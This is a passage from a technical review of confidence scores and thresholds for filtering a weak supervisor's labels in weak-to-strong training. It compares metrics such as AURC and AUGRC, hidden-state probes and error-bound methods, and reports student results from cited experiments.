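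AURC weights the most confident mistakes most heavily, because a wrong label near the top of the ranking raises the error rate at every later cut-off, especially when few labels are kept. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives a formula for the weight of each error. Among 10,000 labels, an error ranked first has a weight of 9.8, while one ranked 5,000th has a weight of 0.69.

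Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that confident errors can reverse comparisons based on the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). On CIFAR-10, one method was more accurate than another and better at ranking its correct predictions above its errors, but it had a worse AURC because of a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or had the wrong reference label. A developer whose trusted answers contain mistakes could see the same reversal.

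Their alternative is the *area under the generalized risk–coverage curve* (AUGRC), which averages the last column of the table, the share of all labels that are both wrong and kept. An error in first place then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. AUGRC depends only on the accuracy $a$ and the AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

For the supervisor in the table, AUGRC is 0.3095 × 0.21 + 0.045 = 0.11. This means that the wrong labels the filter keeps, averaged over all levels of coverage, make up 11% of the whole dataset. When Traub and colleagues replaced AURC with AUGRC in a comparison of 13 scores, the top three changed on five of six image datasets.

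#### When AUROC misleads

AUROC is enough to compare two scores on the same weak labels, because at a fixed accuracy a higher AUROC always means a lower AUGRC. AUROC can mislead when the scores come from supervisors with different accuracy. Suppose a second supervisor is right 85% of the time but has the same confidence in every label. Its AUROC is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for the supervisor in the table. Yet at 40% coverage both supervisors' labels have 85% purity, and at any higher coverage the second supervisor's labels are purer. The second supervisor also has a better AUGRC (0.075) and AURC (0.15) than the first. The first is better only for a developer who wants to keep less than 40% of the labels.

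*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* reports that ConfidNet had a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than a method that averages predictions from copies of the network with randomly removed units. But the averaging method made the classifier more accurate, and it had a lower (better) AURC on both datasets.

Some researchers want a measure of ranking alone that still resembles AURC. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking, which leaves 0.132 in the example. Cattelan and Silva argue that this difference still depends heavily on accuracy, so they divide it by the corresponding difference for a random ranking. The result, *normalized AURC*, is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. For the overconfident supervisor, it is 0.132 / 0.250 = 0.53.

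A developer who already knows how many labels to keep can instead compare the scores by their purity at that coverage, although a small checked sample measures purity less precisely.

### Comparisons on image classifiers

The broadest early benchmark is the one in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. It compared about a dozen scores on six image datasets, using convolutional networks and a pretrained vision transformer. The test data included ordinary test images, corrupted images, new varieties of familiar classes and entirely new classes. No method from the literature beat the maximum probability across this range. These are some of the AURCs for convolutional networks on ordinary test images, multiplied by 1,000:

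| Dataset | Maximum probability | Entropy | Maximum logit | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | 62.3 | 62.7 | 90.2 | 143 |
| ImageNet, broad classes | 8.19 | 8.21 | 11.7 | 8.30 |
| Tissue slides, two classes | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.59 | 6.38 | 5.32 |
| House numbers | 4.85 | 4.85 | 5.49 | 4.81 |

The tissue slides were the only two-class task, so entropy and maximum probability necessarily had the same AURC. ConfidNet's AURC was half that, which suggests that a learned predictor can help with yes-or-no labels. But results on that dataset varied a lot between training runs, and ConfidNet's AURC on the wildlife photographs was more than twice the baseline's. The maximum logit was worse than the maximum probability on five of the six datasets.

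Cattelan and Silva reached a more favourable conclusion about simple corrections. They tested scores computed from the logits of 84 ImageNet classifiers and found considerable gains for 58 of them. Their best method subtracts the average logit, divides by the overall size of the logits, and takes the largest result:

$$\text{score} = \max_k \frac{z_k - \bar z}{\left(\sum_j |z_j - \bar z|^{q}\right)^{1/q}}$$

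They chose the power $q$ on held-out images, and fewer than 500 were enough. The gain was largest for EfficientNet-V2-XL, the accurate network that Galil and colleagues found could not exceed 95% purity at any cut-off. Its normalized AURC fell from 0.44 to 0.17, and it could then reach 98% purity while keeping 55% of its predictions. For VGG16, an older network, the method made the ranking slightly worse, raising normalized AURC from 0.18 to 0.20.

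Cattelan and Silva report that the networks that gained were mostly underconfident, with too much probability on unlikely classes. They suspect that training methods such as label smoothing are the cause. Dividing by a suitable measure of logit size reduces the influence of those classes. A yes-or-no supervisor has no unlikely classes to discount, and both this formula and the similar correction from Xia and colleagues give all of its labels the same score. The method is worth trying only for supervisors with several classes, particularly if they were trained with smoothed labels.

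### Comparisons on language models

For language models, whether a score uses token probabilities seems to matter more than which formula it uses. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) had 11 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters classify text, without further training, on five datasets with between 3 and 151 labels each. Scores based on the labels' token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for verbalized confidence and agreement among samples.

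The scores based on token probabilities differed mainly in how they handled labels with several tokens. One uses only the tokens at which the possible labels diverge. If the possible labels are "very positive", "very negative" and "positive", it uses the token "very", but if only the first two are possible, it skips "very" because both share it. This score performed about as well as scoring whole labels and needed 88% to 96% fewer decoding steps on the three largest label sets. Confidence stated on a verbal scale was the best calibrated overall but ranked labels significantly worse. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the reverse for output probabilities, which separated right answers from wrong ones well but had a high ECE.

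#### Probes on hidden states

Learned predictors have the strongest results against the maximum-probability baseline. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, tested nine instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five sets of four-option questions. They measured how each layer changed the model's internal state, including whether it reinforced or opposed the direction of earlier layers. They then used a linear probe to combine these measurements with the maximum probability.

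The probe had a lower AURC than maximum probability alone in 41 of 45 comparisons, but the size of the gain varied widely. On the same MMLU questions, AURC fell from 0.505 to 0.287 for Llama-3.2-3B but only from 0.165 to 0.149 for Qwen2.5-7B. Gains tended to be larger where maximum probability performed poorly.

The probes need trusted answers, and Eusebi and colleagues used 8,000 labelled questions per dataset to fit and tune each one. A developer with that many trusted answers might do better to fine-tune the supervisor on most of them. The study didn't test how much of the probes' gain would remain with a fine-tuned supervisor, or with only 200 labels for the probe.

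A simpler predictor may detect much of what a probe detects. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.814 for a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.778 for a predictor that used only features of the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.683 for hidden states alone and 0.681 for log-probabilities combined with features of the question. A developer should therefore compare a probe with a simple model that receives the confidence score, the text's length and its topic. With only 200 checked labels, a difference of 0.035 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

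Probes may improve on other scores more for small models. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared probes with other scores on medical questions. The probe's AUROC was 0.05 higher than P(True)'s for Gemma-2-2B and 0.04 higher for Gemma-3-4B, but the two scores were about equal for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The probe's AUROC was 0.13 to 0.31 higher than token entropy's across all the models, so comparing a new method only with a baseline as weak as token entropy would greatly exaggerate its value.

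Probes can also complement entropy, which misses confident wrong answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) found that adding a correctness probe generally improved both error detection and filtering. It also warns that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee reliable filtering when the developer can tolerate only very few errors.

### Wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs

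Many of these scores were designed for *out-of-distribution detection*, which means finding inputs unlike the training data. That's a different task from finding wrong labels. Suppose a classifier uses one feature $h$ to separate two equally common classes. The "no" examples are spread around −1 and the "yes" examples around +1, both normally distributed with a variance of 1:

| $h$ | Probability of "yes" | Squared distance to nearest class average |
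|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 4 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | 361 |

The label at 0 is as likely to be wrong as right, but the example is typical of the training data, so the distance score ranks its label above the nearly certain one at 3. Filtering by distance would keep the less reliable label. Distance is more useful for the example at 20, which is unlike anything in the training data. Its high maximum probability is an extrapolation that may be wrong, and only the distance score flags that risk.

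In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, the Mahalanobis distance had a higher (worse) AURC than maximum probability on all six sets of ordinary test images when both used the vision transformer. For house numbers, its AURC was 0.0052, compared with 0.0040 for maximum probability. When the test also included digits that the classifier had never trained on, the distance did better, at 0.124 compared with 0.147.

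The maximum probability can also be good at finding a classifier's errors but poor at recognizing unfamiliar kinds of text. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier to label the parts of speech in newspaper text. Its maximum probability had an AUROC of 0.96 for finding its errors but only 0.61 for telling newspaper text from weblogs. For their film-review classifier, the maximum probability was better at recognizing product reviews as unfamiliar (0.95) than at finding errors on film reviews (0.82).

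Even for unfamiliar text, the specialized scores haven't been clearly better. *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* (2026) trained BERT and GPT-2 to sort scientific abstracts into 176 subjects, then tested how well different scores detected abstracts from subjects missing from the training data. A score based on internal features had no clear advantage over the maximum logit or the maximum probability, and the energy score did worse.

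Another approach is to check whether a prediction survives small changes to its input, though how well this works also depends on the kind of failure. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) rotated, blurred and otherwise slightly altered images and measured how much the predictions changed. On clean images, this found errors less well than maximum probability in every family of models. For one group of convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. They explain this by proving that a label can flip only if its logit margin is small relative to the change in the logits, so flips mostly repeat information already in the margin. But when an attacker had altered images to fool the classifier, consistency separated them from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37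 for maximum probability.

When a weak supervisor labels data that resemble its trusted examples, as it often does, the maximum probability, or the equivalent logit margin, is the sensible default. If the unlabelled data come from another source, a distance score can identify unfamiliar examples, but their labels may still be correct. The developer should use the score to choose extra examples to check, and discard unfamiliar examples only if the checks find that the supervisor is less accurate on them.

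## Choosing a threshold for keeping labels

A stricter threshold keeps fewer labels, but a larger share of them are correct. A developer can set a fixed threshold, keep a fixed share of the labels, set a quota for each class, or use checked labels to find a threshold that meets an error target. Only the last method can guarantee anything about the share of kept labels that are correct, and it often discards many correct labels to do so.

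### Fixed cut-offs and fixed fractions

For the overconfident supervisor with five confidence values, the options are:

| Coverage | Labels kept | Purity | Accuracy of the last group added | Right labels discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 5,200 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 3,600 |
| 60% | 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 2,200 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |

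Purity is an average over all the kept labels, so it falls more slowly than the accuracy of the labels being added. Raising coverage from 40% to 60% lowers purity only from 0.85 to 0.80, but 30% of the 2,000 added labels are wrong.

A fixed cut-off is easy to apply, but its effect depends on calibration. In the first section's example, a cut-off of 0.9 keeps 4,000 of the supervisor's labels at a purity of 0.85 on raw scores, but 2,000 at a purity of 0.90 after recalibration. *SemiScope* (2026), which filters labels for security data, tunes the cut-off between 0.5 and 0.99 instead of fixing it in advance. At 0.5, the filter keeps every label in a yes-or-no task. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey of methods in which a model learns from its own labels, warns that very high cut-offs rely too heavily on a confidence score that may be biased by a small labelled sample.

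Keeping a fixed fraction of the labels, starting with the most confident, doesn't require calibration, but it keeps the same number of labels however bad they are. On the harder task in the section on recalibrating without labels, the most confident 40% were right only 67.5% of the time. A cut-off of 0.9 on scores calibrated for that task would have kept nothing.

The developer also has to choose what fraction of the labels to keep. In question-answering experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept as many labels as the supervisor had got right, up to 2,000. They counted the right labels using trusted answers. A developer wouldn't have these answers but can estimate the number by checking a sample. For the supervisor in the table, this rule without the 2,000 limit would keep 7,000 labels at a purity of about 0.77, compared with 1.0 for a perfect ranking.

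### Quotas for each class

Both rules can change the balance between classes. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 weak labels are "yes", but the supervisor is less confident about them, so only 200 of the 4,000 labels above the cut-off are "yes". Filtering has then reduced the share of "yes" labels from 20% to 5%. A developer can see this without any checked labels by comparing the class shares before and after filtering.

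*Dual-Domain Fusion for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) combines a confidence cut-off with an equal number of examples per class. In the example, keeping 2,000 labels of each class would include every "yes" label, even those close to guesses. Keeping the most confident 40% of each class would give 800 "yes" and 3,200 "no" labels, which preserves the original ratio between the classes.

Another option is to set a separate cut-off for each class. *Learning Semantic-Aware Threshold for Multi-Label Image Recognition with Partial Labels* (2025) argues for this because the scores of right and wrong labels are distributed differently in each class. It also describes an earlier method that gives common classes a high cut-off and rare classes a low one. This keeps more labels for rare classes, but a larger share of them may be wrong.

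Quotas apply to the supervisor's labels, not the true classes, so if the supervisor labels too few examples "yes", a quota based on its labels will preserve that error.

### A cut-off that meets an error target

Suppose a developer wants at most 10% of the kept labels to be wrong. A cut-off with 10% errors in the checked sample isn't enough, because the true error rate may be higher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore add a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality. If $n$ checked labels are above the cut-off and a share $\hat r$ of them are wrong, the upper bound is

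$$U = \hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The true error rate exceeds $U$ with probability at most $\delta$ if the cut-off is chosen in advance. The rule uses the lowest cut-off at which $U$ is no higher than the target, because that keeps the most labels.

With 200 checked labels above the cut-off, 20 of them wrong, and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.10 + 0.087 = 0.187. To meet a 10% target, the developer would need about 150 checked labels above the cut-off with none wrong, or about 600 with 5% wrong. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it allows for the largest possible variance. An exact binomial calculation is the better choice because it gives a tighter bound, about 0.14 for 20 errors in 200.

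Only checked labels above the cut-off count towards $n$. If a developer checks 1,000 random labels from the supervisor in the table, about 200 will be in the most confident group. The typical Hoeffding bound is then 0.187 for that group and 0.211 for the top two groups together. With a 20% target, the rule would keep only the top 2,000 labels, even though the true error rate among the top 4,000 is 15%.

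Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested the rule on chess puzzles, using their trained network to score the weak labels. With 3,000 checked labels, a target error rate of 0.10 and $\delta = 0.1$, the rule gave a cut-off of 0.895. This kept 16.1% of the remaining labels, with an error rate below the target.

#### The cost of trying many cut-offs

The guarantee holds for one cut-off chosen in advance, but the rule searches for one that passes. Each bound can fail by chance, and the search favours cut-offs whose checked labels happen to contain few errors. With 20 independent bounds at $\delta = 0.05$, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 64%. Bounds computed from the same sample are related, so the risk is lower but can still be well above 5%.

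The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of cut-offs. The chess experiment had 3,000 candidate cut-offs, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that with the correction the lowest bound was about 0.151, so no cut-off met the target. With the roughly 474 checked labels above the chosen cut-off, the correction raises the margin from 0.049 to 0.104, which exceeds the target even if none of those labels is wrong. Their main result therefore uses the uncorrected bound, which carries a weaker guarantee.

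They suggest two remedies: testing only about 100 cut-offs, or choosing the cut-off on one part of the checked sample and computing the bound on the other. Neither would have been enough for the chosen cut-off to meet the target. Their figures imply that with 100 candidates the lowest Hoeffding bound would still be about 0.13 or more. With an even split, the bound at the chosen cut-off would be about 0.12. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the exact binomial bound would have helped more. With 100 candidates that included the chosen cut-off, the exact bound at that cut-off would be about 0.09, which meets the target.

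#### Guarantees that need fewer checked labels

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) avoids the correction by controlling a different quantity, the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset. A model labels the examples it is confident about, and experts label the rest.

The share of all labels that are both kept and wrong can only grow as the cut-off falls, because a lower cut-off never removes a wrong label. The error rate among the kept labels can move either way. The method starts from the strictest cut-off and lowers it until the upper bound on this share first exceeds the limit. It can go too far only if the bound is wrong at the point where the true share first exceeds the limit. The chance of failure is therefore no higher than for a single cut-off, however many the method tries.

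With 200 checked labels and a 5% chance of failure, a typical bound for the supervisor in the table is 0.088 when the method keeps 4,000 labels and 0.158 when it keeps 6,000. If the limit is 0.10, the method keeps 4,000. A developer who discards the other labels instead of sending them to experts can still use the result. At most 1,000 of the 10,000 labels are both kept and wrong, so at most 25% of the kept labels are wrong, compared with a true figure of 15%.

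Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, control the expected error rate among the kept labels. Their method compares each new label's confidence with that of the checked labels known to be wrong. Apart from random tie-breaking, the resulting rule is simple. If a cut-off keeps $j$ of $m$ new labels, and $w$ of the $n$ checked labels are wrong and above it, the cut-off passes when

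$$\frac{m}{j}\cdot\frac{w+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The left side estimates the error rate among the kept labels, with one extra error added for safety. With 200 checked labels, the supervisor in the table would typically have 12 errors in its top two groups, which gives (10,000 / 4,000) × (13 / 201) = 0.16. Adding the third group raises the estimate to 0.21. With a 20% target, this rule would therefore keep at least 4,000 labels, whereas the Hoeffding rule would usually keep none with the same sample.

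This guarantee is weaker because it covers only the average error rate over many repetitions, so the error rate on any single dataset may exceed the target. On difficult mathematics problems with a 5% target, Huang and colleagues report an error rate of 4.72%, compared with 11.32% for a competing method. On another set of mathematics problems, their method kept 95% of a 4-billion-parameter model's correct answers, while the best alternative kept 43%. The guarantee also assumes that the checked and unchecked labels come from the same data. Choosing the checked labels at random ensures this.

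### Learning a score for the threshold

*Threshold-based auto-labelling* labels a dataset in rounds. In each round, people label some examples, a model trains on them, and the system accepts the model's labels whose confidence is above a cut-off chosen on checked data. The next round repeats this on the remaining examples. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that even seemingly bad models can accurately label a reasonable part of a dataset, but that doing so may take a prohibitive number of checked labels.

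A later paper, *Pearls from Pebbles* (Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues, 2024), replaces softmax confidence with a score trained for deciding which labels to keep. Its method, Colander, splits the checked labels into two parts. It trains a small network on one part to accept as many labels as possible with few errors. The network takes the outputs of the model's last two layers as input. The number of accepted labels isn't a smooth function, so training replaces each yes-or-no decision with a sigmoid. Colander then uses the other part to choose the final cut-offs.

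These are the results with ordinary training and a 5% error target:

| Dataset | Softmax: error, coverage | Temperature scaling: error, coverage | Colander: error, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4.1%, 85.0% | 7.8%, 94.2% | 4.2%, 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.8%, 14.0% | 7.3%, 23.2% | 3.0%, 78.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 6.0%, 48.2% | 9.7%, 60.7% | 2.5%, 80.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 11.1%, 32.6% | 16.3%, 37.4% | 1.4%, 59.2% |

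Temperature scaling increased coverage but missed the error target on every dataset. Colander met the target on all four and had the highest coverage. In a separate single-round test on CIFAR-10, the model was right only 55% of the time. Colander accepted half of the model's labels, and 3.4% of those were wrong.

These gains required 500 checked labels for the digits, 1,600 for the newsgroup messages and 8,000 for each of the other two datasets, plus more to tune the settings. All four tasks had at least ten classes, so it's unclear how large the gains would be with a yes-or-no supervisor.

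The rule for the final cut-offs also has weaknesses. It adds a margin of $C\sqrt{\hat r(1-\hat r)}$ to the observed error rate $\hat r$, where $C$ is a constant. This margin doesn't depend on the number of checked labels, and it is zero whenever $\hat r$ is zero, so five correct labels above a cut-off would be enough to pass.

The paper also describes setting a cut-off for each class by grouping the checked labels by true class. Suppose 80 of a supervisor's 100 confident "yes" labels are right, and it never confidently answers "no" when the truth is "yes". The error rate above the cut-off is then zero among examples that are truly "yes", but 20% of the confident "yes" labels are wrong, so a developer should group by the supervisor's label instead.

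*Rethinking Confidence Scores and Thresholds in Pseudolabeling-based SSL* (Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to *pseudolabels*, the labels a model assigns to unlabelled data during its own training. Its method can use a single cut-off for all classes when there are too few checked labels per class. On CIFAR-100, replacing a fixed softmax cut-off with this method raised the final model's accuracy from 59.1% to 69.1%, but on photographs of house numbers it lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 96.5%.

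The comparison favours the new method because it had more trusted labels. On CIFAR-100, the models trained on 2,500 labelled images, while the method used another 6,000 to learn its scores and cut-offs. The other methods could have trained on those images too. A developer with that many trusted labels should test whether they are more useful for training the supervisor than for learning scores and cut-offs.

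### How filtering goes wrong

Even when a filter meets its error target, it may remove most of the hard examples. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report the difficulty of the competition mathematics problems that their trained score kept for a 1.7-billion-parameter supervisor:

| Difficulty rating | Problems available | Problems kept | Right labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 | 80% |
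| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 | 67% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 | 65% |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 | 19% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 | 21% |

Problems rated 4 or higher for difficulty made up 67% of the available data but only 12% of what the filter kept. Only 10 of the 51 labels kept for these problems were right. Overall purity was still 0.69 because most of the kept problems were easy. A student trained on the kept labels would see few hard problems, mostly with wrong answers.

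Without difficulty ratings, a developer can compare the kept and discarded examples by length, topic and source. If the filter has discarded nearly all of one group, the developer should check extra labels from that group, because overall purity is a poor guide to their accuracy. A cut-off that works for easy examples may be far too low for hard ones.

A strict filter may also leave too few examples to train the student. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained their chess students on 50,000 puzzles each. At 16.1% coverage, keeping that many would require about 310,000 weak labels. Weak labels are easy to produce, so the simplest remedy is to label more data. If no more data are available, the developer can accept lower purity or give doubtful labels less weight instead of discarding them.

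Confident errors are harder to remove. Suppose 500 of the supervisor's 2,000 most confident labels score above 0.995, and 150 of those are wrong because it labels sarcastic reviews by their literal meaning. Raising the cut-off to 0.995 would lower purity from 0.90 to 0.70. An error rate that stops falling, or rises, as the cut-off becomes stricter is a warning sign of this problem. A random checked sample of 200 would contain only about ten labels above 0.995, with about three errors, so the developer should also check 50 to 100 labels from the top of the range. The developer should reweight these extra labels before including them in the overall accuracy estimate.

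Such errors may be more common when the supervisor has few trusted labels. *When Confidence Fails* (2025), which studies models that label every pixel of an image, found that filters with a confidence threshold kept many more false labels when there was less labelled data.

Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model is confident but always wrong on one group of examples, and unsure but always right on another. Any cut-off that keeps the correct labels also keeps the wrong ones. They suggest recalibrating confidence separately within known groups, which would rank the correct labels above the wrong ones. If the developer doesn't know which examples belong to the group the model gets wrong, separating the two groups requires a score that uses more information than the supervisor's confidence.

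## Whether confidence filtering helped in weak-to-strong experiments

Filtering can leave a higher share of correct weak labels without producing a better strong student, so researchers have to train students on both filtered and unfiltered labels to see whether it helps. The few published comparisons have conflicting results, partly because they used supervisors of very different quality and filtered different amounts of data.

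### Keeping only the most confident labels

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested the simplest form of confidence filtering by training the strong student on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class about which the weak supervisor was most confident. On both language tasks and chess puzzles, this helped when the weak labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, but not once accuracy reached about 70% to 80%. The weak labels were typically well calibrated, so inflated confidence probably doesn't explain why filtering didn't help at higher accuracy. The experiment was preliminary and not carefully tuned, and they reported no student scores, so the size of the gains is unknown.

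One likely explanation is that such a strict filter discards too much data. If errors in yes-or-no labels are random, a rough rule from learning theory is that $n$ labels with accuracy $a$ are worth about $n(2a-1)^2$ correct ones. For the overconfident supervisor from the earlier examples, this gives:

| Coverage | Labels kept | Purity | Equivalent correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.70 | 1,600 |
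| 80% | 8,000 | 0.75 | 2,000 |
| 60% | 6,000 | 0.80 | 2,160 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 0.85 | 1,960 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 0.90 | 1,280 |

A moderate filter helps here, but keeping only 20% of the labels is worse than not filtering.

The rule can also reproduce how the effect of filtering depends on supervisor accuracy. In the section on small models, a supervisor with 54% accuracy was reliable on a tenth of its questions and guessed on the rest. 1,000 of its labels are worth about 6 correct ones, and keeping only the most confident 20% raises that to 32. For the supervisor with 82% accuracy, the same filter lowers the value from about 410 to 128. Real weak labels have systematic errors, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off between the number of labels and their accuracy.

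### Filtering by the student's confidence instead

EleutherAI repeated the basic weak-to-strong experiment in 2024, using Qwen1.5-0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets. Llama 3 8B did better than its supervisor on 21 of them, and every model was almost perfect on the other four.

EleutherAI also tested a "confidence-window" loss, which is easy to mistake for filtering by the supervisor's confidence. If $f(x)$ is the student's current probability of "yes", the loss leaves out every example where

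$$\left|f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| > t.$$

The loss drops examples the *student* is confident about and trains on those it is unsure about. Only the threshold $t$ comes from the supervisor, as the median confidence of the weak labels, measured as distance from 0.5. If $t$ is 0.35, the loss drops an example when the student's probability of "yes" is above 0.85 or below 0.15, regardless of the weak label. It can keep a label the supervisor gave a probability of 0.99 and drop one the supervisor gave 0.51, because it compares only the student's confidence with $t$. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether filtering by supervisor confidence works.

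In the EleutherAI experiments, neither the window loss nor the auxiliary confidence loss that Burns and colleagues had introduced was convincingly better than ordinary cross-entropy. The auxiliary loss mixes the weak label with the student's own answer. Suppose the supervisor wrongly gives "yes" a probability of 0.80, and the student leans towards "no", which counts as 0. With equal weights, the target for "yes" becomes (0.80 + 0) / 2 = 0.40, which makes "no" the more likely answer. Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 typically recovered nearly 80% of the performance gap on language tasks with this loss, compared with about half without it. In EleutherAI's experiments, the auxiliary loss did better than cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). The student there was much smaller than GPT-4, and Burns and colleagues had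 also seen little effect at that scale.

### Comparing scores at the same number of labels

Uzunoğlu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of confidence scores. Every student in a comparison trained on the same number of examples, so the results depend on which examples each method selected. They compared random selection with four scores:

- the supervisor's log-probability for its answer, averaged over tokens
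- the same log-probability after adding five worked examples to the prompt
- verbalized confidence
- a learned predictor, which they call a neural trust function

To build the predictor, they ran the supervisor on questions with trusted answers and recorded whether each label was right. They then trained a small neural network to predict this from the supervisor's last-layer hidden state at the final token of its answer. For multiple-choice questions and mathematics, the trusted answers came from different datasets than the ones the supervisor labelled for the student.

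#### Multiple-choice questions

These are student accuracies in per cent, averaged over five tests. The supervisors were the smallest models in each family, OLMo2-1B (43.1% accuracy) and Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%).

| Student | Random | Log-probability | With worked examples | Learned predictor | Trusted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 49.0 | 49.2 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 49.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 69.3 | 69.2 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
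| OLMo2-13B | 74.7 | 75.1 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.2 | 59.4 | 61.8 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 74.0 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.0 | 85.7 | 86.5 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Ordinary log-probability filtering changed accuracy by only −0.3 to +0.4 points. With five worked examples in the prompt, the gain was 0.4 to 3.2 points. Those examples may have improved the labels as well as their ranking by confidence, since the supervisor's answer is the option with the highest score.

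The learned predictor may have trained on some of the questions it later scored, which would inflate its results. Its AUROC was at least 0.996 on the two ARC science tests and OpenBookQA, but only 0.69 to 0.85 on SciQ and SocialIQA. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on about 100,000 labelled questions from MMLU and attribute its strong performance mainly to the amount of data. But MMLU itself has only about 16,000 questions, and the much larger training file distributed with it also includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA.

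On SciQ and SocialIQA alone, the learned predictor raised student accuracy by an average of 1.3 points over random selection. Log-probability raised it by 1.0 point with worked examples in the prompt and by 0.3 points without them. The predictor was therefore only slightly better than log-probability with worked examples on these two tests, where overlap is less likely.

#### Chess and mathematics

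The students learned to predict the best move in chess puzzles. For mathematics, they trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the weak label's answer.

| Task, supervisor → student | Random | Log-probability | Verbalized | Learned predictor | Trusted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, OLMo2-1B → 1B | 34.7 | 37.1 | 35.2 | 37.4 | 37.7 |
| Chess, OLMo2-1B → 7B | 37.0 | 39.9 | 37.7 | 41.2 | 52.9 |
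| Chess, OLMo2-1B → 13B | 38.3 | 40.7 | 38.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess, Qwen3-0.6B → 0.6B | 10.6 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 15.5 | 14.9 |
| Chess, Qwen3-0.6B → 1.7B | 22.1 | 23.0 | 17.9 | 25.4 | 23.0 |
| Chess, Qwen3-0.6B → 4B | 27.0 | 36.9 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Chess, Qwen3-0.6B → 8B | 33.7 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Chess, Qwen3-0.6B → 14B | 38.1 | 37.5 | 33.4 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Maths, Qwen3-1.7B → 4B | 19.6 | 20.7 | 18.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
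| Maths, Qwen3-1.7B → 8B | 26.0 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B → 8B | 27.2 | 26.7 | 27.1 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B → 8B | 26.8 | 27.3 | 26.5 | 27.4 | 28.4 |
| Maths, Gemma3-1B → Llama3.1-8B | 43.0 | 41.3 | 44.2 | 51.1 | 51.7 |

Log-probability filtering helped in seven of the eight chess comparisons, usually by one to three points. The 9.9-point gain for Qwen3-4B is much larger than the others and may partly reflect chance, since the published significance tests don't compare log-probability with random selection. On mathematics, log-probability filtering helped in two comparisons and hurt in three.

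Selecting labels by verbalized confidence did worse than random selection for four of the five Qwen chess students and all four Qwen mathematics students, although some of the mathematics differences were only 0.1 points. The poor chess results fit the earlier finding that verbalized confidence from Qwen3-0.6B ranks labels about as well as chance.

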